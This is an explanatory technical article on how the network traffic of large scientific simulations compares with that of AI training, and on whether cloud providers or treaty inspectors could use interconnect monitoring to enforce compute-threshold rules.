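# Network Traffic of Scientific Simulations Compared with AI Training

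## What crosses the interconnect and which compute rules might use it

Large scientific simulations and the training of large AI models run on the same kind of machine, a cluster of thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic) joined by a fast network called the interconnect. Both alternate between computing on the accelerators and exchanging data among them. Laws in Europe and the United States now impose duties relating to AI models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Researchers have proposed that a cloud company or an international inspector could recognise such training from outside, partly by watching the network, without reading anybody's code or data. The same monitoring would also cover a climate model running on the cluster. If an observer mistook it for AI training (a false positive), the job's owner would have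 to explain what it was.

### Why a parallel program must communicate

A job that runs on thousands of accelerators would need too much memory or time on one. The programmer splits it into processes, called ranks, and usually assigns each rank to one accelerator. Each rank works on the data in its own memory, and when its next calculation depends on data that another rank holds, that data must be sent to it. In a weather model, a rank needs data from neighboring regions because the air there pushes on the air in its own region. In AI training, groups of accelerators process different text, then combine their results so that they all apply the same change to the model. Each repetition of the program's main loop is called a step, which is a small advance of simulated time in a simulation and one training iteration in AI training.

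The data travel over two networks with very different speeds. The scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, runs inside a server (a node) or a rack. The scale-out network, such as InfiniBand or Slingshot, runs between nodes. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) gives a delay of a few hundred nanoseconds and a bandwidth above 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for scale-up links, compared with microseconds and 25 to 200 GB/s for scale-out links. Programmers put the heaviest exchanges on the scale-up links where they can, so an observer monitoring traffic between nodes doesn't see those exchanges.

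### Four kinds of message

Four ranks, numbered 0 to 3, are enough to show the patterns that matter here.

A point-to-point message has one sender and one receiver. For example, rank 0 can send an array to rank 3 without involving ranks 1 and 2. The other patterns combine many such messages.

In a halo exchange, ranks that hold neighbouring regions of a simulated space swap boundary data. Suppose a program tracks the temperature along a rod of 400 cells and gives each of four ranks 100 consecutive cells. Updating a cell requires the values of the cells on either side. Rank 1 holds cells 101 to 200, so it needs cell 100 from rank 0 and cell 201 from rank 2, and it sends them its own end cells in return. Six messages cross the network in every step, and ranks 0 and 3 exchange nothing with each other. In three dimensions, the boundaries are faces. A cube with 100 cells along each edge holds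 a million cells, about 59,000 of them on its surface. Doubling the edge length multiplies the work by eight but the boundary by only about four.

An all-reduce is a collective, a communication step in which a whole group of ranks takes part. It combines values from all ranks, usually by adding them, and gives every rank the result. If four ranks hold 3, 5, 2 and 7, all four end with 17. They can do this in two rounds. In the first, ranks 0 and 1 exchange values and add them, while ranks 2 and 3 do the same. In the second, ranks 0 and 2 exchange and add their sums, as do ranks 1 and 3. This way, 1,024 ranks need ten rounds. Iterative equation solvers in simulations perform an all-reduce of a few numbers, called a global reduction, to check how close they are to a solution. Training performs a much larger all-reduce, the gradient all-reduce, with roughly one value for each model parameter.

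For long arrays, communication libraries often arrange the ranks in a ring. With four ranks, rank 0 sends only to rank 1, rank 1 to rank 2, rank 2 to rank 3 and rank 3 back to rank 0. Each rank cuts its array into quarters. In each of the first three rounds, every rank sends a quarter to the next rank, which adds its own values to it. Each rank then holds one finished quarter, and three more rounds pass the finished quarters around the ring until every rank has all four. With *n* ranks, each stage takes *n* − 1 rounds, as Bonato and colleagues describe. A rank therefore sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the array. This is 1.5 times with four ranks and almost exactly twice with a thousand, so adding accelerators barely changes how much each one sends.

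In an all-to-all, every rank sends a different piece of data to every other rank in its group. For example, if four ranks each hold one row of a four-by-four table and the next calculation needs the columns, rank 0 keeps the first entry of its row and sends the second to rank 1, the third to rank 2 and the fourth to rank 3. The other ranks do the same, for a total of 12 messages. For *n* ranks the total is *n*(*n* − 1), which is more than a million for 1,024 ranks. Simulations that compute Fourier transforms in parallel rely on this pattern, as do "mixture-of-experts" language models, which route each fragment of text to a few specialised sub-networks on different accelerators.

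An observer can draw each pattern as a grid, with senders down the side and receivers across the top. The all-to-all fills every square off the diagonal. The halo exchange along the rod fills the squares next to the diagonal, and the ring all-reduce fills the squares on one side of it, plus one corner square. A simple simulation and the gradient all-reduce of a training job can therefore look much the same in a list of who exchanges data with whom, and the observer needs message sizes and timing to tell them apart.

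### What one message costs

Network researchers describe the time to deliver a message of *m* bytes with a formula from a model called LogGP:

T = L + (m − 1)G + 2o

Here *L* is the latency, the time the first byte takes to cross the network. *G* is the time for each further byte, the inverse of the link's bandwidth. The overhead *o* is the fixed time a processor spends on each send and each receive, which is why it is multiplied by two. The name also contains *g*, the shortest interval between two messages from the same network card, and *P*, the number of processors.

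Suppose *L* and the two overheads total 4 microseconds, about the delay between nodes on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, and the link carries 25 GB/s (200 gigabits per second), so *G* is 0.04 nanoseconds per byte. Sending a single 8-byte number then takes about 4 microseconds, nearly all of it latency and overhead. A 100-megabyte message takes 4.004 milliseconds, and the fixed delay is only a thousandth of that. The fixed delay and the transfer time are equal at about 100,000 bytes. Messages far larger than that are limited by bandwidth, so doubling it would nearly halve their time, but it would barely help far smaller messages, which are limited by latency.

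A rank that sends 8-byte numbers one at a time, each waiting for the one before, moves 2 megabytes per second, less than a ten-thousandth of what the link can carry. The byte count will therefore suggest an idle link, even if the network is holding up the whole program. Large messages fill the link, so they are easy to see in the byte count.

The evidence on training is mixed, so simulations and training can't be neatly divided into latency-limited and bandwidth-limited workloads. Bonato and colleagues recorded the communication of real AI jobs and used the LogGP model to predict their running time on slower networks. Cutting the bandwidth to 20 gigabits per second made a training step of Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, take nearly 30 times as long on 128 GPUs. Bandwidth had little effect on Grok, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs,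 but raising the delay between nodes from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond increased its predicted running time from about 11 seconds to 31. On 16 GPUs, the same increase in delay made less than 0.3% difference. Latency matters more on larger systems because a ring all-reduce runs as a chain of rounds, 2,046 of them on 1,024 ranks, and each round adds the latency again.

Millisecond delays are typical of links between cities. Within the 1 to 50 microseconds of production supercomputer networks, latency had a negligible effect on either model. The calculation also leaves out congestion, which can be considerable, so its running times are lower bounds. Bonato and colleagues collect measurements from earlier studies in which latency ranged from 3.6 to 6.5 microseconds on Alps and from 1.9 to 132 microseconds on the Italian machine Leonardo. An observer who learned a program's timing on Alps could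 not count on it being the same on Leonardo.

### What an observer can record

Four instruments could be used. The time resolutions below are typical, and an operator could often get finer ones by collecting more data.

| Instrument | What it shows | Time resolution | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port counter, in a switch or network card | Running total of the bytes that have passed one port | The interval between readings, often seconds to minutes | Who the partner was, the size of messages, anything shorter than the interval |
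| Flow record, from a switch or router | Which two ports exchanged how many bytes, and when | The life of the flow or the export interval, often seconds to minutes | Single messages, content |
| Packet capture, at a network tap | Time, addresses and length of each packet, and its content if nobody has encrypted it | A microsecond or better | Traffic inside the node; whatever the sampling skips |
| On-chip link counter, in the accelerator | Bytes over each scale-up link | The interval between readings, down to fractions of a second | Content, and the size of single messages |

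*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies and other compute providers already collect the network bandwidth used between nodes, along with power consumption, to keep the service healthy. Some providers also collect data from inside the node, but they can hardly do so on "bare-metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software. Counters on the scale-up links are data of this kind, so on bare-metal servers the provider is left with the traffic between nodes. That share of the traffic is shrinking as scale-up links connect more GPUs. In the Azure cluster on which Bonato and colleagues traced Grok, for example, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in a rack.

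A network tap, which copies the data passing a point in the network, gives the most detail but is the most difficult option to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares two places to install one. A tap on the individual chip would cover its links to memory and to other accelerators, but those links carry terabytes per second over proprietary technology, and the hardware would have to be redesigned to fit the tap. A tap at the level of the server or above, on a network card, cable or switch, would handle about 100 GB/s and more open specifications, but it would miss traffic that stays inside the server. In either place, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it must either sample at random or process the data as it passes.

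Encryption is the other obstacle. Some accelerators offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data in use and in transit. An observer tapping an encrypted link cannot read the content unless the owner discloses a key. The observer would still see most of the sizes, addresses and times, and would again have to judge the program by its traffic pattern.

### Who proposes to classify workloads, and from what

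Heim and colleagues want providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, partly by classifying the type of job each customer is running. They name scientific computing as a non-AI use of AI accelerators, and they think a provider could probably tell it apart by observable properties. They describe frontier training in 2024 as using tens of thousands of accelerators at fairly constant utilisation, with communication patterns that follow from how the developer has divided the model and little traffic to the outside internet. The provider would first list the hardware configurations big enough for such training, then collect labelled examples of jobs on them and set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then ask large customers to declare what they are running and check the declarations with the classifier, with a human follow-up where confidence is low.

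It is less clear than the proposal suggests how well this would distinguish a simulation from AI training. The only property it ties directly to scientific computing is numerical precision, because AI jobs commonly use numbers with fewer bits than simulations do. Measuring precision requires counters on the chip, and the proposal describes monitoring a single customer this closely as unusual. For network bandwidth, it gives the general expectation that different kinds of job have different communication patterns. The 95% accuracy it cites comes from a classifier that distinguished ten AI model architectures from one another on one research cluster, using examples that the researchers had largely produced themselves.

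They concede that a 5% error rate may be too high when flagged jobs are reported to a regulator. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training, and a classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others, so most of the flags would be false.

Baker and colleagues describe network taps for a more ambitious purpose, verifying a treaty between states that do not trust each other. The taps are meant to cover workloads that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The inspecting side installs tamper-evident taps that log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the kernels, the small programs that the accelerators execute. The inspectors re-run some of the kernels on chips that both sides have secured. They also check that the sample fits the program the owner declared, which Baker and colleagues call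 an unsolved problem.

They also consider how to handle non-AI jobs in AI data centres. The owner could move them to other chips, or solve the scientific problem with a neural network and submit to the checks for AI. The inspectors could re-run a physics simulation between two of its saved states, chosen at random, and check whether the result matches. They could skip confidentiality where the work is not sensitive. Or they could classify the job as non-AI from its code, the cluster's architecture or its data movement patterns. Only classification by data movement depends on simulations and training producing different network traffic. It is also the least intrusive option, because the simulation's owner need not hand over anything.

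Other designs also rely on network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, makes network taps the default means of capturing evidence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of proposals for verifying AI agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that large-scale training stands out because it needs high bandwidth between clusters of chips. It suggests that verifiers with temporary access to sample a data centre's jobs could learn which patterns of power draw and network activity are innocuous. High bandwidth does distinguish large-scale training from the many uses of accelerators that need little communication. But large simulations also need a fast interconnect, so whether verifiers could recognise them as innocuous depends on whether the samples included any.

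In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list as an open question whether jobs can be reliably sorted into training, inference (the use of a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. They want methods that preserve the customer's privacy and keep working when hardware and algorithms change, or when a customer adds noise or splits a job across several accounts. Their example of a usable signature is processor utilisation. The detectors that researchers have since built rely on signals other than network traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, use a GPU's electrical trace, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own telemetry.

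### The compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic, or of computing capacity, above which a rule on AI applies. The first prominent American one came with *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, Section 4.2 required reporting on certain models and computing clusters. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. A cluster was covered, whatever ran on it, if its machines were in a single data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, so neither test is in force.

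Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission's AI Office reported on its enforcement work at a meeting in Brussels on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

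California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, adopted the 10^26 threshold for what it calls a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York has begun to register developers above the same revenue line, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Federal legislation exists only in draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that a draft circulated in October 2026 would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim,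 Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act in November.

The European and Californian laws leave developers to count operations themselves, and neither law requires anyone to monitor a network. Traffic analysis would serve as a check on what a developer has reported, or as a way to find one who reported nothing.

Converting operations into accelerators and days shows how large a job such a check must handle. This calculation assumes that each accelerator performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the nominal 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100. At that rate, ten thousand accelerators perform 4×10^18 operations per second and need 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

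| Threshold | Where it appears | Accelerator-days | Time on 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53; Order 14110 (rescinded) | 2.9 million | 290 days |
| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | 290,000 | 29 days |
| 10^23 operations, biological sequence data | Order 14110 (rescinded) | 2,900 | 7 hours |

The time needed to reach 10^26 operations depends heavily on the assumed rate per chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies only 2.1×10^14 useful operations per second per chip. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would take 540 days. With newer chips running at 10^15 useful operations per second each, 10,000 would take 116 days.

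The order's test for clusters converts in a similar way, but it counts peak capacity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so reaching 10^20 takes about 100,000 of them, or half as many if the faster 8-bit arithmetic is counted. A supercomputer with 10,000 such accelerators would have reached a tenth of the threshold. The condition on network speed would not have exempted it, since Alps already meets that condition with 200 gigabits per second.

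Accelerator-days also set an upper bound on what any of a customer's jobs can have computed, without anyone having to classify the jobs. They are the number of accelerators rented multiplied by the time, and providers keep both figures for billing. At the rate assumed above, a customer with 10,000 accelerators for 20 days cannot have passed even the European threshold in that time. The bound covers only one provider, so a developer can escape it by continuing the same training run elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total.

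## Training a large language model

A language model uses billions of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Training adjusts these parameters slightly on each pass through a loop, which repeats many thousands of times with nearly the same network traffic on each pass. The best-known part of that traffic is the gradient all-reduce, but in a large model it is one of several exchanges, and some of the heaviest take place within a single node.

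### One iteration

The program reads text as tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. Each iteration processes a batch of tokens, typically millions for a large model.

In the forward pass, the tokens run through the model's layers in order. Each layer produces an array of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces predictions, which the program compares with the real text to measure the error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Accelerators that worked on different parts of the batch exchange their gradients and combine them. The optimiser uses the combined gradients to update the parameters, and the next iteration begins.

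NVIDIA (2026) estimates in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* that the forward and backward passes together take about six operations per parameter per token. The company also calculates that training Llama 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, requires 810 GB of memory for the parameters, 1,620 GB for the gradients, 4,860 GB for the optimiser state and 5,575 GB for the activations. Together these would fill the memory of 161 H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB each. Developers must therefore divide the model as well as the text across GPUs, and each way of dividing the model produces different network traffic.

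### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every rank holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The ranks exchange no data until the backward pass produces gradients. They then combine these gradients with an all-reduce, often around a ring, in which each of *n* ranks sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S* bytes, where *S* is the size of the gradient array in bytes.

Each stage of the ring is also a collective by itself. The adding stage is a reduce-scatter, and the stage that passes the finished pieces around is an all-gather. Each accounts for half of the bytes.

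Sharded data parallelism runs the optimiser between the reduce-scatter and the all-gather. After the reduce-scatter, each rank has the combined gradients for one *n*th of the parameters. It stores optimiser state for that share only and updates those parameters, and the all-gather then distributes the new parameters instead of the gradients. The number of bytes sent stays the same if parameters and gradients have the same precision, but each rank needs much less memory. In fully sharded data parallelism, each rank also stores only its share of the parameters, gathers each layer from the other ranks when it needs it, and discards it afterwards. If it gathers the layers in both the forward and backward passes, an iteration has two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, and each rank sends 3(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S* bytes.

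The all-reduce can therefore be almost absent from a program's own logs. In *NIXT*, Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) logged the collectives of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 as it trained on 2,048 H100s. Reduce-scatters carried 58.5% of the bytes and all-gathers 41.2%, leaving less than 0.4% for all-reduces and broadcasts. Someone who sees only which ports exchange data would hardly notice the difference, because a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather around the same ring moves data between the same pairs of ports as an all-reduce.

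Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 16 GPUs, in four nodes of four, with two bytes per gradient. The gradient array is then 16 GB, and each GPU sends 2 × 15/16 × 16 = 30 GB per iteration. If the ring visits the GPUs node by node, one GPU in each node sends its 30 GB to the next node over the scale-out network, while the other three send theirs over NVLink. The scale-out network therefore carries 30 GB of the 120 GB that each node's GPUs send.

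If the node has four ports of 200 gigabits per second, it can send 100 GB/s, and the 30 GB takes 0.3 seconds. This assumes that the communication library runs several rings at once through different ports. Through a single port, the transfer would take 1.2 seconds. The volume leaving the node would fall to 24 GB if the GPUs in each node first combined their gradients over NVLink, and each then exchanged a quarter of the array with its counterparts in the other nodes. Gradients of four bytes would double either volume.

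Bonato and colleagues traced a job of this shape, Llama 8B on 16 GPUs in four nodes of Alps. One iteration had 202 collectives per GPU, but only 15 distinct ones. They counted two collectives as the same if they matched in type, algorithm, data size, number of ranks, ring order and a few technical settings. Twelve of the 15 were ring collectives of various sizes. The other three were reductions of single numbers, which resemble the global reductions of a simulation but carry a negligible part of the traffic.

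The modelled iteration time was 0.84 seconds. Sending 30 GB at the ports' full speed would take more than a third of that time. Each node would send 36 GB/s on average.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the accelerators into groups, called stages, and assigns each stage a run of consecutive layers. The program splits each rank's share of the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one at a time, so the first stage can start on the next micro-batch while the second works on the previous one. A rank sends activations to the next stage in the forward pass and gradients of the same size to the previous stage in the backward pass.

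The size of each message follows from the model:

message size = tokens in the micro-batch × hidden size × bytes per number

A model's hidden size is how many numbers represent each token between layers. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 76 billion parameters, slightly larger than Llama 70B, with a hidden size of 10,240 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. With one sequence per micro-batch and two bytes per number, a message with the numbers for every token is 42 MB and takes 1.7 milliseconds to send at 200 gigabits per second. With a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the message would be 168 MB.

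Stages wait at the start of an iteration for the first micro-batch to arrive, and at the end for the last one to come back. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, Li and colleagues estimate that each stage is idle for about (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of an iteration. With eight stages and 32 micro-batches, each stage would be idle for about 18% of the time. Developers can reduce this idle time by giving each stage several separate blocks of layers instead of one, but every micro-batch then passes through the stages several times. The Nemotron run used 12 blocks per stage, which multiplied the number of messages by about 12.

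The stages of a pipeline communicate in the same pattern as a halo exchange along a rod. Each stage exchanges data with its immediate neighbours, and the two ends do not usually communicate with each other. Li and colleagues observed this pattern as two diagonal lines on the grid of senders and receivers. They also found a negligible volume of traffic between the first and last stages, which share a table of token representations in these models.

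The ratio of data-parallel to pipeline traffic falls as the number of micro-batches rises, because each micro-batch adds pipeline messages while the gradient exchange stays the same size. In calculations for one iteration on 128 GPUs, *MonkeyTree* (2026) puts the data-parallel traffic entering the network at 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for Llama 70B and 29.4 times for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In Li and colleagues' 76-billion-parameter model, 32 GPUs held each copy, so each GPU had 4.75 GB of gradients and would send about 9.5 GB in a ring with many copies. A GPU in a middle stage sends 84 MB of pipeline traffic per micro-batch, so its pipeline traffic would equal its data-parallel traffic at about 113 micro-batches per iteration.

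### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. Each rank in a group multiplies the activations by its part of the layer's parameters, and an all-reduce sums the partial results before the next calculation can begin. Li and colleagues count four all-reduces per layer and micro-batch, or six if the program saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them in the backward pass.

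Each all-reduce operates on an array as large as a pipeline message. In the 76-billion-parameter model, with groups of four, a rank sends 63 MB per all-reduce and 377 MB per layer and micro-batch. For one layer, a rank therefore sends nine times as much data as a pipeline message contains, and each stage has several layers. In models with 39 to 145 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of all traffic.

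Most of this traffic stays on the scale-up network, because the calculation usually has to wait for the result. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 B200 GPUs in 63 nodes. Tensor parallelism stayed on NVLink among the eight GPUs in each node, while the gradient all-reduce ran across all 63 nodes, each with eight 400-gigabit-per-second ports. The cluster had separate networks for storage and management, so saving a copy of the model to disk wouldn't show up in the training network's traffic.

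The balance is different in the Nemotron logs, where 70% of the recorded bytes crossed between nodes and 30% stayed on NVLink. Part of the difference could come from the number of micro-batches between gradient exchanges, since each one adds tensor-parallel traffic. Jia and colleagues' tool also samples collectives instead of recording all of them, so its shares are approximate. Its breakdown covers only collectives, not pipeline messages.

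### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators. One all-to-all takes the tokens to their experts and another brings the results back. The backward pass repeats both. A rank sends roughly this much in each all-to-all:

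tokens × experts per token × hidden size × bytes per number × (*e* − 1)/*e*

Here *e* is the number of ranks that share the experts.

DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters, has 58 such layers, so a forward pass needs 116 all-to-alls and the backward pass another 116. With 4,096 tokens, eight experts per token, a hidden size of 7,168 and 64 ranks, the formula gives 231 million numbers per all-to-all, or 462 MB at two bytes each. Sending that much data at 50 GB/s, a typical speed between nodes, takes 9.2 milliseconds. NVIDIA measured the same time with a standard all-to-all on H100s, and 4.6 milliseconds with software that avoids sending the same token twice to the same place.

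Whether this traffic appears on the scale-out network depends on the hardware. NVIDIA tuned DeepSeek-V3 training for two clusters, using 64-way expert parallelism on both. On 1,024 H100s in nodes of eight, each group of experts spans eight nodes, so the all-to-all traffic crosses the network between them. On 256 GB200s, where NVLink joins 72 GPUs in a rack, that traffic stays within the rack. Training the same model therefore produces a dominant pattern on the first cluster's scale-out network that is absent from the second's.

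Expert parallelism can also shrink the gradient all-reduce. The GB200 run used all 256 GPUs for four pipeline stages of 64 ranks each, leaving room for only one copy of each expert. The experts hold most of the parameters, and with only one copy of each, their gradients need no all-reduce. The H100 run had eight stages and two copies of each expert. Larger runs would have more copies and would need to all-reduce the expert gradients.

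The router chooses experts while the program runs, so the amount of data each pair of ranks exchanges varies from batch to batch, whereas in a Fourier transform the division of the data fixes these amounts in advance. Li and colleagues found some regularity in a small mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters. The all-to-all that returns the results mirrors the one that sends the tokens out, and the backward pass repeats the same amounts. Over the first 500 iterations, the traffic also became more even across pairs, because training encourages the router to use all experts equally. The traffic could therefore look more like that of a Fourier transform later in a run.

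### How the largest runs combine them

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network software that Meta built for Llama 4 to support training runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. At that scale the cluster fills several buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, and the GPUs can send more data than the links between buildings, or between large sections of one building, can carry.

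Meta arranged the forms of parallelism by how much network delay each could tolerate. Tensor parallelism uses the fastest links. Expert and pipeline parallelism come next, and pipeline messages, which are 1 to 128 MB, may cross between sections of the network. Data parallelism covers the longest distances, because its large transfers can usually run while the accelerators compute.

The outermost layer of data parallelism has two levels. Each group of about 4,000 GPUs holds a copy of the model, sharded across its ranks. Each group trains on different text, and the groups combine their gradients with an all-reduce at the end of every iteration. Meta chose a ring for this all-reduce because each GPU then has only two neighbours, which limits congestion on the long links. If a machine fails, its whole group drops out while the others continue, and the group can rejoin once it is repaired.

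For the reduce-scatters and all-gathers of sharded data parallelism, Meta adopted algorithms that need fewer rounds than a ring, because each round over a long link adds a large delay. In recursive doubling, for example, a rank exchanges data with partners at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 1,024 ranks, each rank has ten partners instead of two, as in a ring. Software that detects only rings would miss part of the training traffic even if nobody tried to hide it.

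The traces that Bonato and colleagues collected show how differently two such layouts depend on the network. They recorded Llama jobs on Alps, which has Nvidia GH200 chips and 200 gigabits per second between nodes, and Grok jobs on an Azure cluster with GB200 chips and 800 gigabits per second. The Grok traces cover jobs from 16 to 4,096 GPUs and take up more than 2 terabytes. The researchers made the traces with a tool from *ATLAHS* (Shen, Jordan and colleagues, 2025). It combines a GPU profiler's timings with logs from NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, and rebuilds every collective as a chain of sends, receives and calculations. From these chains, Bonato and colleagues predicted the running time at 4,096 GPUs to within 10% of the measured time.

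For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, raising the bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the modelled iteration time. Raising it from 800 to 1,600 made little further difference. Latency had almost no effect until it reached about 100 microseconds. Bandwidth had little effect on Grok because computation took up most of its running time. Above 50 microseconds of latency, about 22,500 messages between nodes had to wait for one another, so each additional microsecond added 22.5 milliseconds to the run.

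This difference cannot be attributed to the models alone, because Grok ran on a different machine, with four times the bandwidth between nodes, NVLink across whole racks and 32 times as many GPUs. On H100s, the all-to-all communication of DeepSeek-V3 must leave the node, and NVIDIA found that it took 40 to 60% of the training time before optimisation. A program with low sensitivity to bandwidth can still send a lot of data over the network, because a transfer that runs during a calculation may not delay the program at all.

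### What blurs the burst

In its simplest form, training alternates between a long calculation with little network traffic and a burst of traffic as processors exchange gradients. Several common techniques spread the burst out, divide it up or make it less frequent.

Overlapping the gradient exchange with computation spreads the traffic over more of the iteration. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layer first, and the program can send these while it works on the earlier layers. In the example with 8 billion parameters, suppose that computation fills the whole iteration of 0.84 seconds. The backward pass does about two thirds of the arithmetic, so it lasts 0.56 seconds. If the exchange is spread evenly over that time, each node sends 54 GB/s for 0.56 seconds instead of 100 GB/s for 0.3 seconds. Sharded training also sends data during the forward pass, because each layer's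 parameters must arrive before the layer can run.

Programs also collect gradients into buckets and send each bucket as soon as it is full. In the Nemotron run, the main data-parallel transfers were 13 to 27 MB each. *Tools-CC-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes data-parallel transfers as several to tens of gigabytes, sent a few times per iteration, and tensor and pipeline messages as tens of megabytes, sent thousands of times. The gigabyte range fairly describes the total for a large model, but the separate transfers in the Nemotron logs were as small as typical pipeline messages, so an observer could not rely on message size to tell the two apart.

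Pipelines stagger the traffic further. *HyGra* (2026) describes bandwidth between nodes rising as the first micro-batches reach one stage after another, staying steady, then falling to zero as the last ones finish. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), which profiled an iteration of a 7-billion-parameter GPT model, demand from data parallelism also comes in steps, because the number of simultaneous transfers varies. Transfers can also interfere with each other, as in Shen and colleagues' example of data-parallel rings congesting the links that pipeline messages need.

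With gradient accumulation, a rank adds up the gradients of several micro-batches in its own memory before exchanging them. With eight micro-batches instead of one, each node in the example would send its 30 GB only once every eight forward and backward passes. Without a pipeline, the bursts become rarer but stand out more clearly. In a pipeline, ranks also send activation messages between the bursts.

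Some training methods, such as DiLoCo, synchronise much less often. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for many iterations and then exchanges only the accumulated change. If each of the four nodes in the example formed a group and they synchronised every 100 iterations, the average traffic leaving a node would drop from 36 GB/s to about 0.36 GB/s. The GPUs in each node would still exchange gradients in every iteration, but over NVLink, so the scale-out network would carry one transfer every 84 seconds and almost nothing in between.

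Infrequent measurements can hide bursts that are present in the traffic. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese cluster for developing language models, collected network data every 60 seconds and notes that this smooths out bursts shorter than a second. One minute would contain 71 iterations of the Llama 8B job, so the port counters would show an almost constant load. The cluster's switch counters also combined the traffic of all jobs that shared a section of the network, so nobody could attribute the bytes to a particular job. Finer records preserve much more detail. *LLMPrism* (2025) proposes reconstructing a training job's timeline from flow records alone.

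### How often an iteration repeats

Three quantities largely determine the length of an iteration: the size of the model, the number of tokens in the batch and the speed of the accelerators together. Ignoring any time spent waiting for the network,

iteration time = 6 × parameters × tokens per batch / (accelerators × useful operations per second)

With 10,000 accelerators each performing 4×10^14 useful operations per second and a batch of 16 million tokens, an iteration would take 1.7 seconds for a model with 70 billion parameters and 9.7 seconds for one with 405 billion. Doubling the batch size doubles the time, and doubling the number of accelerators halves it. Developers can therefore partly choose how long an iteration takes, although very large batches eventually make training less efficient.

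Iteration times in real jobs cover a wider range. *EROICA* (2025) reports on a video-generation model whose iterations should have taken 8.5 seconds but took 10.5. NVIDIA does not give iteration times for DeepSeek-V3, but they can be calculated from the batch size (8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens each) and the number of tokens each GPU processed per second.

| Job | Accelerators | Seconds per iteration | Basis |
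|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 16 GH200 | 0.84 | Modelled from a trace by Bonato and colleagues |
| Video-generation model | 3,400 H800 | 8.5 to 10.5 | Measured, *EROICA* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 23 | Calculated from throughput measured by NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 33 | Calculated from throughput measured by NVIDIA |

Power engineers also study this cadence, because accelerators draw less power while they wait for data. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings that repeat every one to few tens of seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of one swing every 1 to 20 seconds. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a drop in power every few seconds, at the end of an iteration.

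*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes a narrower range of 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second. The range is based on electricity grid reports that linked data centres to oscillations of about one per second, not on a survey of training jobs. A detector limited to this range would miss three of the four jobs in the table.

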